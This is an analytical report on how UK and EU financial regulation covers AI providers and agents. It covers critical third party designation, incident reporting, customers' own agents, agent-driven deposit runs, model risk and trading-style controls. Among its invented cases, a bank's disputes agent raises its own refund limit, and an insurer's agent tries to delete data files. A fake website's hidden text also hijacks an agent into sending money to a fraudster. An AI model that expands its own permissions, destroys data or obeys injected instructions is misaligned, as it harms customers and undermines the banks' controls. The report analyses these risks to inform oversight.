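The Treasury designated the UK's first critical third parties in July 2026. They were subsidiaries of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, which the Treasury describes as the largest cloud providers to the UK financial sector. On 17 November it added BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3 (Wraight, 2026, *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*). These five mostly supply data, payment services and investment technology.

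The Treasury Committee had asked for the major AI and cloud providers to be designated, and the July designations met the cloud part of that request. Its chair, Meg Hillier, welcomed them. She added that "there may come a time" when the government has to consider specific AI firms, according to HSF Kramer's *HM Treasury makes first designations under UK CTP regime* (2026). The Treasury told the committee that it expects further designations but intends to keep the total small.

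The EU moved earlier, and its first list of critical providers, from November 2025, included the European arms of Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft, IBM and Bloomberg, according to National Technology News' *AWS, Google, Microsoft and others considered 'critical' tech providers to financial sector*. At a conference in Paris on 2 December 2026, officials indicated that specialist AI developers would probably meet the criteria in future. Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026) reports that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is on the list and that there is no timetable for adding them.

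Google, one of the designated companies, develops its own AI models and sells access to them through Google Cloud. But oversight covers only a supplier's systemic services, and the Treasury's July press release, *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers*, doesn't list those services. A bank that rents a model from Google Cloud therefore shouldn't assume that anyone is overseeing the model.

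### Whether oversight would reach a model's behaviour

Mills describes three risks that no firm can deal with alone:

- Many firms may depend on one model provider, so an outage, a security breach or a model that gets worse affects them all at once.
- Firms with similar models may make similar decisions, for instance by withdrawing from the same group of customers.
- Regulators may not see how concentrated the supply of models has become until something goes wrong.

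Designation suits outages and breaches well, because the regulators could make a model provider test its recovery and tell all its customers promptly when something fails. It would do little to stop lenders from making similar decisions, since a provider can run a reliable service while thirty lenders use it to reject the same applicants. Nor can it, by itself, show regulators where firms depend on the same provider, because they have to notice that concentration before they can recommend a designation. The reports on supplier arrangements that firms must submit from March 2027 should help regulators notice it.

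A model that gets worse is a harder case, because the UK regulators' oversight covers only the resilience of a supplier's services. Their rules define an incident as something that seriously disrupts such a service, or that seriously threatens the availability, authenticity, integrity or confidentiality of firms' data and other assets. Suppose an update makes twenty banks' own payment-repair agents get 1% of repairs wrong, putting wrong account numbers into the banks' records. The provider still answers every request on time, and nobody breaks into its systems. A regulator could argue that the update had damaged the integrity of those records, but the provider could reply that it never touched them.

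The requirement to manage changes systematically is more promising. The regulators could ask how the provider tests a new version, how much warning it gives customers, and how fast it can restore the old one, without having to decide what a good repair looks like.

If each of the twenty banks repairs 40,000 payments a day, the bad update causes 8,000 wrong payments a day across the group. If the provider first routed only one request in twenty to the new version, there would be 400 a day. A single bank can ask for a gradual release, but it can't make the provider do the same for its other customers. An overseer is in a better position to require that.

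DORA's text is slightly more helpful because it requires the lead overseer to assess how a supplier ensures the quality of its services, as well as their security and availability. An EU overseer would therefore have firmer grounds to ask about a model that had deteriorated. But an overseer is unlikely to know how often a model misreads account numbers at a particular bank, so each bank would still need its own tests.

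### Foreign developers and models sold through the cloud

Firms told Mills that they depend on a core group of US-based models. The UK can still designate US suppliers, and two of its nine designations, BlackRock Financial Management, Inc. and Bloomberg L.P., are US entities. Under DORA, by contrast, a designated supplier from outside the EU has twelve months from designation to set up a subsidiary in the EU, or EU financial firms may no longer use it.

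A local subsidiary gives regulators an office to inspect and a contact, but it may control little of what the provider does. The Treasury designates individual legal entities, not whole corporate groups, and tries to pick the most relevant one. That choice would be awkward with a model provider, because the company that signs contracts with British banks might be a sales office in London or Dublin, while staff in San Francisco decide when to change or withdraw a model. Clancy and Pielichata (2026), in *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list*, similarly reported that regulators' control over cloud companies could be limited even where the list included EU subsidiaries.

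UK and EU regulators signed an agreement in January 2026 to share information and coordinate their oversight of critical suppliers. But they can't order a developer's home government to cooperate. Mills wants authorities to coordinate sooner when an AI problem crosses borders.

Many banks access a model through a cloud company that regulators already oversee, which helps with some failures. If the cloud company runs its own copy of the model, regulators can examine whether the computers and network behind it would survive a serious disruption. They can also ask the cloud company what it would do if the developer withdrew the model, because a designated supplier has to manage the risks from its own suppliers.

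The developer stays outside the regime, although it decides how the model behaves and when to retire it. The regulators could tell the cloud company to obtain longer notice from the developer. Whether the cloud company succeeded would depend on how much the developer needed its business.

Oversight through cloud companies can also hide how widely firms use a model. Suppose ten banks use a developer's model through one cloud company, ten through another and ten directly from the developer. Each supplier has ten direct customers, so a regulator that looked at only one supplier would miss twenty of the thirty banks. To count them all, it would have to combine the banks' reports, and those reports would have to name the model's developer as well as the direct supplier.

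### Open-weight models

An open-weight model raises a different problem, because there may be no supplier to oversee. If fifty banks download the same model and run it on their own computers, the developer can't cut them off, and an outage at its offices affects none of them. The shared dependence on one supplier that designation is meant to address is largely gone.

The banks still share the model's flaws. If an attacker finds wording that reliably redirects one bank's agent, the same wording will probably work on many of the others. The provider of a hosted model could block the attack centrally for every customer, but with an open-weight model, fifty banks have to learn about the problem and fix it separately, some more slowly than others. The financial industry faced a similar problem in December 2021, when researchers disclosed a serious flaw in Log4j, a free logging tool maintained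 largely by volunteers, and companies all over the world had to search their own systems for it.

The UK test applies to companies that provide services to financial firms. A developer that has published a file and has no contract with the banks probably doesn't meet it. Even if the Treasury could designate such a developer, most of the duties would make little sense, because the developer delivers no service that could be interrupted, doesn't know who its users are, and can't take back the copies they have downloaded.

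Even without designating a provider, regulators could ask firms which open-weight models their important services use, and warn all the users of a model when one firm finds a serious flaw in it. This would need better records than the new supplier reports will provide, because a bank that downloads a free model has no supplier to report. If a cloud company hosts the model for its customers, regulators could oversee that company, at least for availability and security.

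### The case against designating AI developers

The UK regulators plan to recover the cost of oversight through fees. In November 2026 they opened a consultation on how to calculate the fees, and it closes on 19 January 2027. They also asked for income data from suppliers that think they might be designated next. Financial News' *Regulators seek views on how to recover cost of overseeing cloud providers* (2026) reports that the earlier consultation on the rules drew 62 responses, in which suppliers wanted to limit compliance costs and financial firms wanted more accountability from suppliers. Banks may pay for some of that accountability through higher prices. Cost is a weak objection to overseeing the largest AI developers, but a stronger one when a developer is small and has only a few important customers in finance.

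Designation means that a company's failure would be dangerous, but banks could also mistake it for official approval. The Treasury told the Treasury Committee that designation "does not imply any judgement on the quality, security or reliability" of a supplier's services. The regulators also say, in the FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026), that it is not the same as authorisation.

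A bank's purchasing team may read it differently. Given two similar models, the team could easily prefer the one whose developer the Bank of England oversees, which would increase the concentration that worried regulators. According to Business Quarter, Marc Andries, who directs the joint oversight under DORA, said in Paris that AI companies had shown interest in joining the framework. They may simply want clear rules, but some have probably noticed the commercial value of being on the list.

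The Treasury designates companies rather than models, so a new version doesn't restart the process. This addresses the objection that sounds strongest, which is that designation takes about six months and new frontier models appear far more often than that. The speed of designation should instead be compared with how quickly banks move between developers. If exit plans and switching layers worked as well as their supporters hope, a developer could lose much of its importance to finance within a year, though it would then be less critical too.

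The regime's overall slowness is harder to dismiss. The first designations came five years after the Financial Policy Committee's conclusion about cloud companies. Designating AI developers wouldn't require a new law, because the existing regime covers any technology that meets its criteria. But a newly designated developer would still need time to map its services and run its first tests.

The Treasury has a reasonable case for waiting to designate AI providers for now. Few firms in the October survey used agents for the most sensitive work, such as initiating payments, or expected to within a year. An outage at a model provider today would probably inconvenience many offices but stop few important services. The Treasury is supposed to designate a supplier only when its failure could threaten the financial system or confidence in it, and designating every popular AI company would weaken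 that test.

Such uses could spread faster than the Treasury can act. Mills suggests closer dialogue between financial authorities and AI developers in the meantime. He points to Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic gave selected organisations controlled access to a restricted model so that they could secure their software. Dialogue is quick to arrange, but a developer can end it at any time. Mills also recommends that the FCA consider asking the government for wider powers under the critical third parties regime, which currently covers only systemic problems.

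The regulators could prepare a recommendation before the test is clearly met by working out now which legal entity they would designate and which of its services banks couldn't do without. If they waited until the new reporting rules take effect on 18 March 2027 and made a recommendation that day, the designation would come around September.

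## Agent failures that resilience rules do not catch

The rules on tolerances, testing and suppliers work best when an agent's failure disrupts a service that the firm has listed as important. But an agent can do harm while every service runs normally. Five invented cases show the difficulty:

- A lender's agent decides 10,000 loan applications a month. As the mix of applicants changes, it gradually starts rejecting 100 sound ones each month.
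- A bank's agent prepares yearly statements of interest, which customers use for their tax returns. The bank has not classed this as an important business service. The agent gets 20,000 statements wrong.
- A bank allows its disputes agent to refund up to £100 without asking. The agent finds that its login lets it raise the limit, and does so. An engineer notices before the agent has used the new limit.
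- A customer gives a personal AI agent her banking password and asks it to move £8,000 to a better savings account. It locks the money up for five years.
- Twenty firms run savings apps whose agents look for the best interest rate. When one bank raises its rate, all the agents move money out of a rival on the same morning.

The table applies the UK rules to each case.

| Failure | Important business service disrupted? | Tolerance breached? | Supplier at fault? | Incident report due? | Could the rules stretch to cover it? |
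|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lending decisions drift | Not visibly | Only if the lender has a limit on wrong decisions | Probably not, since the applicants changed | Only once someone notices, and only if the harm is severe | Yes, with a limit on wrong decisions |
| Wrong interest statements | No | The service has no tolerance | Perhaps | Probably not, though the service's status is no obstacle | Partly, through reporting |
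| Agent raises its own limit | No | No | Probably not, since the bank set up the login | No, because it is a near miss | Yes, with a lower reporting threshold |
| Customer's agent misuses her account | No | No | The agent's supplier may be, but it doesn't work for the bank | Not for one customer | No, it needs rules on authority and loss |
| Agents move savings together | No, payments work perfectly | No | No | Probably not as an operational incident | No, it needs liquidity and market-wide measures |

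### When firms must report an incident

The answers about reporting depend on rules that take effect on 18 March 2027. The PRA explains its rules in supervisory statement SS1/26, which the Bank of England published in March 2026. The FCA's guidance is *Operational Incident Reporting* (2026).

The firm first has to decide whether it has had an operational incident. Both regulators define this as a single event or a series of linked events that disrupts the firm's operations. The event must also either disrupt a service to someone outside the firm or affect the availability, authenticity, integrity or confidentiality of that person's data.

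One of the PRA's examples closely resembles an agent failure. An analyst uploads a faulty payment file, which stops a later check from spotting mismatched transactions. The firm then sends wrong instructions, and many customers' money goes to the wrong place.

The firm reports the incident only if it also meets a threshold. For the PRA, the incident must pose a risk to the firm's safety and soundness, to the protection of an insurer's policyholders or, at the most important firms, to UK financial stability. The FCA's thresholds cover intolerable harm from which consumers can't easily recover, and risks to the soundness of the firm or others in the market, to the stability and integrity of markets, or to confidence in the financial system. The FCA expects firms to report before they breach an impact tolerance.

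Larger firms fill in one form in three phases. They send the first part as soon as practicable and complete the form after resolving the incident. In between, they update it whenever there is a significant change, such as when they find the cause or start a continuity plan. Most smaller FCA firms send a single short report and don't have to update it.

In the EU, DORA relies less on the firm's judgement. Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1772, which supplements it, treats an incident as major if it affects critical services and passes at least two of a set of thresholds. These include:

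- more than 10% of the clients who use the service, or more than 100,000 clients
- more than 10% of the usual daily number or value of transactions
- a duration of more than 24 hours, or more than two hours of downtime for technology that supports a critical or important function
- costs and losses of more than €100,000.

Other thresholds cover reputation, data losses and the number of EU countries affected. A malicious break-in that may lead to data loss can by itself make an incident major.

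| | UK from March 2027 | EU under DORA |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as an incident | An event that disrupts operations and affects an outside user's service or data | An unplanned event that compromises the security of systems and harms data or services |
| Who sets the threshold | Regulators describe the risk, and the firm judges whether the incident poses it | The law sets detailed criteria, many of them numerical |
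| First report | Normally within 24 hours of deciding that the incident passes a threshold; four hours from detection for payment service providers | Within four hours of classifying the incident as major, and within 24 hours of becoming aware of it |
| Final report | Within 30 working days of resolving the incident, or 60 if necessary | Within a month of the latest interim report |
| Repeated small incidents | Linked events count together | Incidents with the same apparent cause count together if they recur within six months and jointly pass the thresholds |
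| Near misses | No incident report | No incident report, though firms may volunteer information about significant cyber threats |

The difference matters in the invented example, where the payment-repair agent made bad repairs for five days, which cost the bank about £1.1 million in losses and checking.

An EU bank would pass the thresholds for duration and cost, so it would have to report the incident if the payments counted as a critical service. EU law uses "security" broadly enough to include data integrity, which weakens any argument that a bad repair doesn't compromise the security of the bank's systems. DORA also measures duration from when the incident began, if the bank can establish that, so noticing late would not shorten the measured duration.

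A UK bank would have more discretion over whether to report. A loss of this size wouldn't threaten a large bank's soundness, so the decision would depend mainly on whether customers had suffered intolerable harm. The FCA's guidance for payment firms gives the example of a software change that blocks more than £5 million of customer payments. The agent's errors, at £480,000 a day, would take over ten days to reach that amount. The £5 million is only an example, though, and a report could be justified much sooner if a few customers lost their house deposits.

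The PRA received 12 responses about its incident reporting thresholds, according to the Bank of England. Several warned that subjective judgements could lead to over-reporting and asked for fixed thresholds like those in the EU's DORA, while others wanted to leave the judgement entirely to firms. The PRA kept its flexible test because the same incident can be trivial at one firm and serious at another.

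That argument is reasonable for outages, whose effects a firm can usually see. It is weaker for an agent's errors, because a firm that has never decided how many wrong payments are too many has little basis for judgement. A bank that sets its own limit, such as 500 wrong payments per disruption, could also use that limit as a trigger for deciding whether to report.

### Errors and near misses below the thresholds

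Under the reporting rules, a firm has to assess an incident whether or not it affects an important business service. Seven respondents asked the PRA to limit the definition of an incident to those services, but it refused because failures elsewhere can also threaten a firm. The 20,000 wrong interest statements contain inaccurate data about customers, so the error could well count as an operational incident. But the bank can send corrected statements, and most customers will recover easily, so the error probably wouldn't meet a reporting threshold.

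It would be better to set an error limit and a stop procedure for any agent that can affect thousands of customers, without giving the service a full impact tolerance, than to add the statements to the list of important business services. A bank that treated every service as important would spread its testing too thinly. The resilience rules don't require either measure for an unlisted service, so supervisors would have to rely on other duties.

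The lender's drift is hard to catch because there may be no single event that anyone could call an incident, even though the agent rejects 1,200 people over a year whom it should have accepted. If a model update had caused the wrong decisions, the lender could treat them as linked events with a common cause, but here the applicants changed gradually. Many of those rejected would also get a loan somewhere else, so the harm might never look intolerable even after the lender found it.

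A limit on wrong decisions would bring drift within the resilience rules if lending is an important business service and the lender can measure its errors. The limit wouldn't settle whether the agent had treated particular applicants fairly, which other rules cover.

The disputes agent that raises its own refund limit causes no loss. SS1/26 excludes potential events that neither disrupt a service nor cause data loss for an outside user. The FCA also excludes incidents that a firm prevents or contains before they reach a threshold. The life insurer in the FSB's case study, whose agent tried to delete data files during testing, would have had no incident to report under these rules.

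If the disputes agent had used its login to read customers' files without permission, the bank might have had an incident even though nobody lost money. The PRA lists access by an unauthorised "party or system" as one way data can be compromised, and an agent is a system. The bank would still have to decide whether the access was serious enough to report.

A firm needn't file an incident report for a near miss, but it still has a general duty to tell its regulators anything they would reasonably expect to know. The FCA reminds firms to consider this duty when they have a near miss. A bank whose agent had rewritten its own permissions should probably tell its regulators. But the duty is vague, and different banks will interpret it differently.

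The case for a lower threshold is stronger for agents than for older technology. Agents have little loss history, so near misses could supply much of the early evidence. If five banks reported that agents from the same provider had raised their own limits, a regulator could warn other banks before anyone lost money. Without those reports, each bank might treat its case as an oddity.

Requiring firms to report every forbidden action an agent attempts could produce too many reports. Suppose 100 firms each have agents that attempt 20 forbidden actions a day, and the firms' controls block every attempt. Reporting them all would produce 2,000 reports a day, or 730,000 a year. Supervisors would struggle to find the few that mattered, and engineers would spend time on forms instead of fixing access controls. Nineteen of the 35 responses to the PRA's consultation commented on its cost estimates,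 and several respondents doubted that even the existing proposal's benefits would justify its costs.

A better threshold would distinguish blocked attempts from failed controls. A blocked attempt is evidence that a bank's controls work, but if an agent gets past a control and happens to do no harm, as the disputes agent did, the bank has only been lucky. Firms could report these harmless failures in a short quarterly summary, and count blocked attempts without describing each one. The PRA already plans to share anonymised findings from incident reports where appropriate, so it could do the same with findings from these summaries.

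Aviation offers a model for a voluntary reporting scheme. Since 1976, pilots and other aviation workers in the US have reported near misses confidentially to NASA, which doesn't regulate them. Their regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration, generally waives penalties for unintentional violations reported to the scheme. Banks would need a similar assurance, because few would volunteer a near miss if doing so was likely to lead to an investigation.

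### Customers' own agents

A customer's personal agent may lock up her £8,000, but the bank has no contract with the company that supplied the agent. The outsourcing rules don't apply, because the company does no work for the bank. The Treasury also couldn't designate the company as a critical third party on the basis of services it sells only to consumers.

The company may still need authorisation from the FCA, depending on what the agent does. Albu lists payment services, financial promotions, credit broking and financial advice among the activities that may require it. The FCA warns that a company can't avoid authorisation by calling itself a technology provider. If the company became an authorised payment firm, the operational resilience rules would apply to it directly, and it would have to set impact tolerances for its important services and report serious incidents.

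It is hard to decide whether a general-purpose agent provides a financial service. A company that makes a web browser doesn't provide a payment service just because people pay bills through the browser. An agent that fills in a payment form exactly as instructed is fairly similar to a browser, but one that chooses the payee, amount and date is much closer to a financial service.

Mills warns that general-purpose tools could influence people's financial decisions without clear oversight. Adapting the regulatory boundary is one of his priorities. In his consumer research, about 26% of people trusted tools such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for financial advice, and few realised they would have no formal route to compensation.

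Other regulators are involved too, because a personal agent may handle private data or shop for its user as well as move her money. The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF) brings together the FCA and the regulators for competition, data protection and communications. Its *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026) explains how existing law applies to personal agents. The DRCF (2026) announced that its members also wrote to ministers in November 2026 about what they expect of companies launching these products. In the letter, quoted in Loosemore's *Latest Agentic Score* (2026), they complain that companies' engagement "has not been consistently early or open". This is worrying because the system depends partly on suppliers asking regulators whether they need authorisation.

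#### Who bears the loss

Under the UK's Payment Services Regulations 2017, a payment is authorised if the customer consented to it in the way she agreed with her bank. The bank must normally refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day, but a customer who was grossly negligent with her password can lose that protection. The regulations predate these agents and don't specify what counts as consent when a customer gives software a goal and never sees the payment.

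If the customer asked only for "a better savings account", the bank could argue that she consented to any reasonable account the agent chose, and she would probably have to accept the result. If she had told the agent never to lock up her money, she could argue more strongly that she had not consented. But the bank received a valid login and could not see her instructions.

It is also unclear who pays if a criminal tricks the agent. Suppose a fake savings website contains hidden text that makes the agent send the £8,000 to a fraudster. Since October 2024, UK banks have had to reimburse most consumers, up to £85,000, when fraudsters deceive them into making a bank transfer. Because the scheme assumes that a person was deceived, a customer whose agent sent the money while she was asleep might have to argue that deceiving her software amounts to deceiving her.

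The law is clearer about authorised companies that start payments on a customer's behalf. The customer approves the payment with her own bank, and the company must have insurance or a similar guarantee. If the payment was unauthorised, the bank refunds her and can recover the money from the company if it was responsible. If agents worked this way, there would be less doubt about who pays. But if an agent were free to choose payees and amounts, it would still be unclear exactly what the customer had approved.

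#### Why banks restrict access

A bank often can't tell a customer's agent from a thief who has stolen her password. Michael Barr, a US Federal Reserve governor, warned that banks may be unable to confirm whether a customer authorised an agent trying to act in her account (Reuters, *Fed’s Barr warns on AI risks to financial system*, 2026). JPMorgan and other US banks blocked agents from customers' accounts, which avoided some fraud and some difficult disputes about losses.

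Agents could also overload a bank. If a million customers each log in once a day, the bank handles about 12 logins a second on average. If 200,000 of them have agents that check their accounts every minute, the agents alone make more than 3,300 requests a second. The resilience rules would clearly cover an outage caused by that traffic, and a bank could test for it now.

Banks also have a commercial motive to block outside agents. Mills expects that whoever controls the agent may decide which products a customer sees, which could weaken the customer's relationship with the bank. A bank that cites security when it blocks every outside agent may also be protecting itself from competition. UK banks must generally give authorised payment companies access, and can refuse only for justified reasons connected with unauthorised or fraudulent use. They have no similar duty to admit an unauthorised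 agent that logs in with a customer's password.

The FCA wants firms to work out how they will recognise an agent, what the customer has consented to and what the agent may do. It also asks them to consider whether to accept an agent's payment instructions at all, and what liabilities they would take on if they did. A bank can't answer these questions well by itself, because every agent might present its authority differently.

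A shared standard that could let an agent prove whom it acts for, and what limits the customer has set, would help more than another resilience rule. The customer might let the agent move up to £8,000, only to accounts in her own name and never for a fixed term. The bank could then have refused the five-year account automatically. Lawmakers would still have to decide who pays when an agent makes a bad choice within those limits, or when somebody forges the proof.

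### When every agent works as intended

The savings agents in the last of the five cases all do their jobs well. Suppose the bank they leave holds £10 billion in easy-access savings, £3 billion of which the agents manage, and has £2 billion in cash and reserves at the central bank. If people moved that £3 billion themselves, at a steady pace over 30 days, the bank would lose £100 million a day and run out of cash after 20 days. If the agents move it in two hours, the cash runs out in 80 minutes.

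The bank's payment service works perfectly during these withdrawals. An impact tolerance encourages the bank to keep payments flowing, even though stopping them would slow the withdrawals. But suddenly refusing to release savings could frighten the bank's other customers and start a larger run.

People can cause a fast run without AI. Customers of Silicon Valley Bank withdrew $42 billion on 9 March 2023, and regulators closed the bank the next morning. The customers had heard that the bank was in trouble, but savings agents might leave a healthy bank for slightly more interest elsewhere.

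In an assessment published on 26 November 2026, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee found that widespread use of autonomous systems could speed up movements of deposits and investments, leaving firms and regulators less time to respond (Business Quarter, *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI*, 2026). This could happen even if each system did what its owner intended. Barr also warned that agents might move deposits faster than banks could respond (EconoTimes, *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs*, 2026).

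Barr argued that traders who rely on a few models trained on overlapping data could react to news in the same way. A fund that sells when prices fall may be managing its own risk sensibly, but if hundreds of funds' agents sell at once, prices fall further and give them all another reason to sell.

Some early evidence suggests that AI models have common preferences. Carlin, Israelsen and Wazzan (2026), in *AI Managed Household Portfolios*, collected daily stock recommendations from several language models. The models recommended undiversified portfolios that leaned towards large companies and stocks that had recently risen, and they chose stocks mainly by how much media attention the company received. Investors following such advice could all buy the same stocks after the same headlines. But the study concerns recommendations to households, so it doesn't show that AI has moved market prices.

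#### How soon this could matter

The FPC considers the use of agents in systemically important functions still limited, which fits the October survey. St. Clair (2026) reports in *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts* that traders think agentic trading is a long way off, partly because of the risk of rogue agents. Traders know the work well, but they also have a reason to hope they are right, since agents could replace them.

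Markets still worry more about other AI risks than about herding by agents. In the Fed's latest survey, 87% of contacts named AI as a salient risk to the financial system. Reuters reports that they pointed to cyber-attacks, complex financing of AI companies and a possible fall in AI earnings. Barr added herd-like trading to these concerns in his speech.

The limited use of agents at banks is only partly reassuring, because customers could adopt savings agents much faster than banks adopt trading agents. Mills reports that one in five UK adults is already open to letting AI make decisions for them. He thinks money could move continuously if enough people delegated their finances, but calls the effect on savings and insurance markets theoretical. For this to happen, banks would need a reliable way to recognise agents and their authority. A standard for doing so could make individual payments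 safer, but it could also make it easier for billions of pounds to move at once.

#### Project Logos

Central banks are trying to study some of these effects before they appear in real markets. In *Project Logos* (2026), the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, announced a simulated financial market in which language-model agents act as portfolio managers. The BIS runs the project with the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank.

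The researchers plan to compare the agents with simulated asset managers that follow fixed rules. They will observe how each kind interprets information, divides money among investments and responds to constraints under controlled conditions. They want to find out what makes the agents' decisions more alike and whether stress and uncertainty amplify the effect. They will also explore interventions that might change the agents' behaviour, according to the BIS's *Project Logos* summary.

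The BIS (2026) lists the project as ongoing and has not published results. The comparison should show whether language models herd more than simple rules do, but it won't show whether they herd more than human fund managers do. A simulation of portfolio managers also won't reveal much about savings agents and deposit runs, which may arrive sooner. The BIS plans to produce a proof of concept and a report with observations and ideas for further research, so regulators shouldn't expect a ready-made limit on how many funds may use the same model.

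#### Measures beyond the resilience rules

A bank could add an agent-driven run to its severe but plausible scenarios, which would help it rehearse who calls the central bank and what staff tell customers. But a better payments fallback wouldn't give it more cash. The main defence against a run is liquidity regulation, which requires banks to hold enough liquid assets to survive a 30-day stress. The standard calculation assumes that about 5% of the most stable retail deposits leave in that time. In the example, agents move 30% of the bank's savings in a morning. If such agents become common, regulators will need to check whether the deposits they control should still count as stable.

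Banks could also offer better rates on accounts that require notice before a withdrawal. Savings apps could spread large transfers over several days, but their customers would lose some interest and might switch to rivals that move money at once. Regulators may therefore have to set common limits. In markets, similar measures could slow agents' orders or pause trading when prices move too fast.

Breeden defended technology-neutral rules to the Treasury Committee, but at a European Central Bank forum in Sintra she acknowledged that existing frameworks "were not built to contemplate autonomous agents", according to Banking Exchange's *Bank of England Warns AI Agents Could Need New Rules*. She also doubted that firms could rely on a person to check everything an agent does. Even if they could, human approval would be a weak defence against herding, because if twenty managers at twenty firms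 each see a sensible request to move money to a better rate, all of them will probably approve it.

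## Model risk, algorithmic trading and accountability rules as alternatives

Other financial rules already cover some of the failures that resilience rules miss. A lender whose agent drifts into bad decisions has a model problem even if its service is never disrupted. Regulators could have based their approach to agents on the rules for models, the rules for trading software, or the duties that firms and their executives owe to customers and supervisors.

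### Model risk management

The main UK text on models is the PRA's *Model risk management principles for banks* (SS1/23). A bank should keep an inventory of its models that records what each is for, how staff actually use it, its limitations and the conditions in which it should perform acceptably. The bank rates each model by importance and complexity. Staff independent of the developers then validate it by checking its inputs, calculations and outputs, and whether it suits the job. Once the model is in use, the bank monitors its performance and revalidates it at intervals that depend on its rating.

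The principles deal with wrong answers much more directly than the resilience rules do. The board should set thresholds for acceptable performance and a tolerance for errors, and the bank should consider restricting a model that falls short. The hypothetical payments bank could use its limit of 500 wrong payments as its tolerance for errors.

The PRA's *SS1/23* (2023) limits its model risk principles to banks, building societies and certain investment firms that have approval to calculate their capital requirements with their own models. Many firms, including insurers, payment companies and small banks without that approval, can therefore run an agent without falling under the principles.

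The AI model behind an agent probably meets the PRA's definition of a model, which covers systems that use statistical or mathematical theories to turn inputs into outputs, even if the outputs aren't numbers. But the payment-repair agent also includes instructions, tools, customer records and a list of bank codes, and a change to any of them can change its repairs. The PRA expects validators to look at data and supporting systems too, so the bank can validate the whole agent, but it would be difficult to do so as often as these changes require.

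If the bank revises the agent's instructions weekly and changes a tool monthly, and the provider updates the model monthly, there are 76 changes a year. Checking 3,000 repairs after each change, at five minutes a repair, would take 19,000 hours a year and cost £570,000 at £30 an hour. The bank could avoid most of this work by automatically testing the agent on old payments with confirmed answers and keeping manual checks for the biggest changes.

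Firms raised similar concerns at three roundtables that the Bank of England held in late 2025. Risk teams were still cautious about AI, which may delay its introduction, and participants disagreed about whether that much caution was justified. Possible reasons for the caution included a shortage of AI expertise and a wish to show supervisors full compliance. Several participants thought the usual validation, which emphasises understanding how a model turns inputs into outputs, would become unsustainable as agents spread. They wanted more emphasis on testing, monitoring and limiting what the whole system does.

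These firms want to deploy AI, so they would benefit from easier validation. But the PRA's research supports part of their complaint. In October 2025, the PRA met chief risk officers from 21 firms (PRA, 2025). *Model Risk Management AI and ML Roundtable* (2025), the PRA's slides from those meetings, warns that popular tools for explaining a model's outputs are likely to mislead when the inputs are correlated, as they usually are in real data. The research tested simpler models than those behind agents, and larger models are unlikely to be easier to explain.

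The PRA thought banks monitored AI models too rarely, and said six months between checks may be too long for a model that adjusts itself. At a 1% error rate, the payments bank would send about 73,000 wrong payments in six months. The PRA also suggested tracking small changes, because they can add up to a large one that nobody has approved.

A model might deteriorate too quickly for anyone to repair it, so the PRA told banks to consider approving a fallback model in advance and, in extreme cases, having a kill switch. Resilience teams would recognise both ideas. The PRA seems to accept that even good validation will sometimes fail.

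### The gap in US guidance

US regulators have excluded AI agents from their model guidance. In April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, replaced guidance from 2011. According to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the new guidance does not cover generative or agentic AI because these are "novel and rapidly evolving". The agencies expect it to be most relevant to banks with over $30 billion in assets, and they won't criticise a bank for not complying with it. They plan to ask for information about banks' use of AI, including agents.

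The exclusion doesn't make agents any safer, and banks must still manage the risks, as the American Banker opinion article *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* argues. Patrick Harker (2026) argues in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* that examiners already have some tools to make sure these systems operate safely.

In November 2026 the OCC (2026) gave its examiners a framework aimed mainly at the systems that the April guidance leaves out. It calls them "super intelligence", a term a recent executive order applies to AI. Under the framework, the strength of a bank's controls could depend on what would happen if an agent failed and how much authority it has, rather than on how advanced it is. A simple rule-following agent that can start payments might therefore need stricter controls than a sophisticated model that drafts internal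 documents.

Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes what a bank might record before it deploys an agent, including what the agent is not designed to do, which systems it may use, and when the bank should suspend it. The bank could monitor rare events that cause serious harm as well as average performance. None of this is enforceable, but an approach that starts from an agent's actions suits agents better than one that starts from a definition of a model.

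### Rules for trading algorithms

Algorithmic trading rules are the closest existing rules for software that acts. They apply when a program decides details such as whether, when and at what price to place an order, with little or no human involvement. The EU's technical standard, RTS 6, has applied since January 2018, and the UK kept its own version after leaving the EU. Grant Thornton's *Firms urged to act as FCA review reveals shortfalls in algo trading* describes RTS 6 as a minimum baseline, to which the PRA's supervisory statement SS5/18 adds prudential and operational expectations.

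Under RTS 6, a firm must test an algorithm away from live markets and then launch it within preset limits, such as a maximum number and value of orders. Controls at order entry block orders that are too large or too far from the expected price. Staff monitor trading in real time, and alerts must appear within five seconds of the event. The firm must be able to cancel all outstanding orders immediately. Its yearly self-assessment includes a test at twice the highest volume of the past six months. Order limits like these could have stopped Knight Capital's faulty router within moments.

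Detailed rules don't guarantee good controls. In August 2025 the FCA published a review of ten firms that trade with their own money. Most understood their obligations, according to Linklaters' *FCA finds shortcomings in algorithmic trading controls*, but the FCA found weaknesses in governance, testing, deployment and surveillance for market abuse. Lewis's *FCA multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* lists out-of-date documents, inconsistent test records and unclear ownership of trading controls. RTS 6 had applied for more than seven years by then. Ten firms are a small sample, but they specialise in algorithmic trading software, and a bank that is new to agents will probably find good controls harder to achieve.

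### Trading-style limits for the payment-repair agent

The payments bank could copy most of these controls. On an average day its agent makes about 28 repairs a minute and releases £2 million an hour. The limits below are illustrative.

| Trading control | Equivalent for the agent | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Limited launch | Begin with one simple fault | Missing references only, 500 payments a day |
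| Maximum order value | Largest payment the agent may release | £10,000 |
| Cap on messages | Repairs per minute | 70 |
| Cap on total exposure | Value released in any 60 minutes | £5 million |
| Limit on repeated orders | Payments to any account number that the agent entered | Five, until a member of staff confirms the account |
| Price limits | Checks on the amount and the recipient | Amount unchanged, and the name matches the account |
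| Volume test | Twice the busiest day | 160,000 payments in a day |
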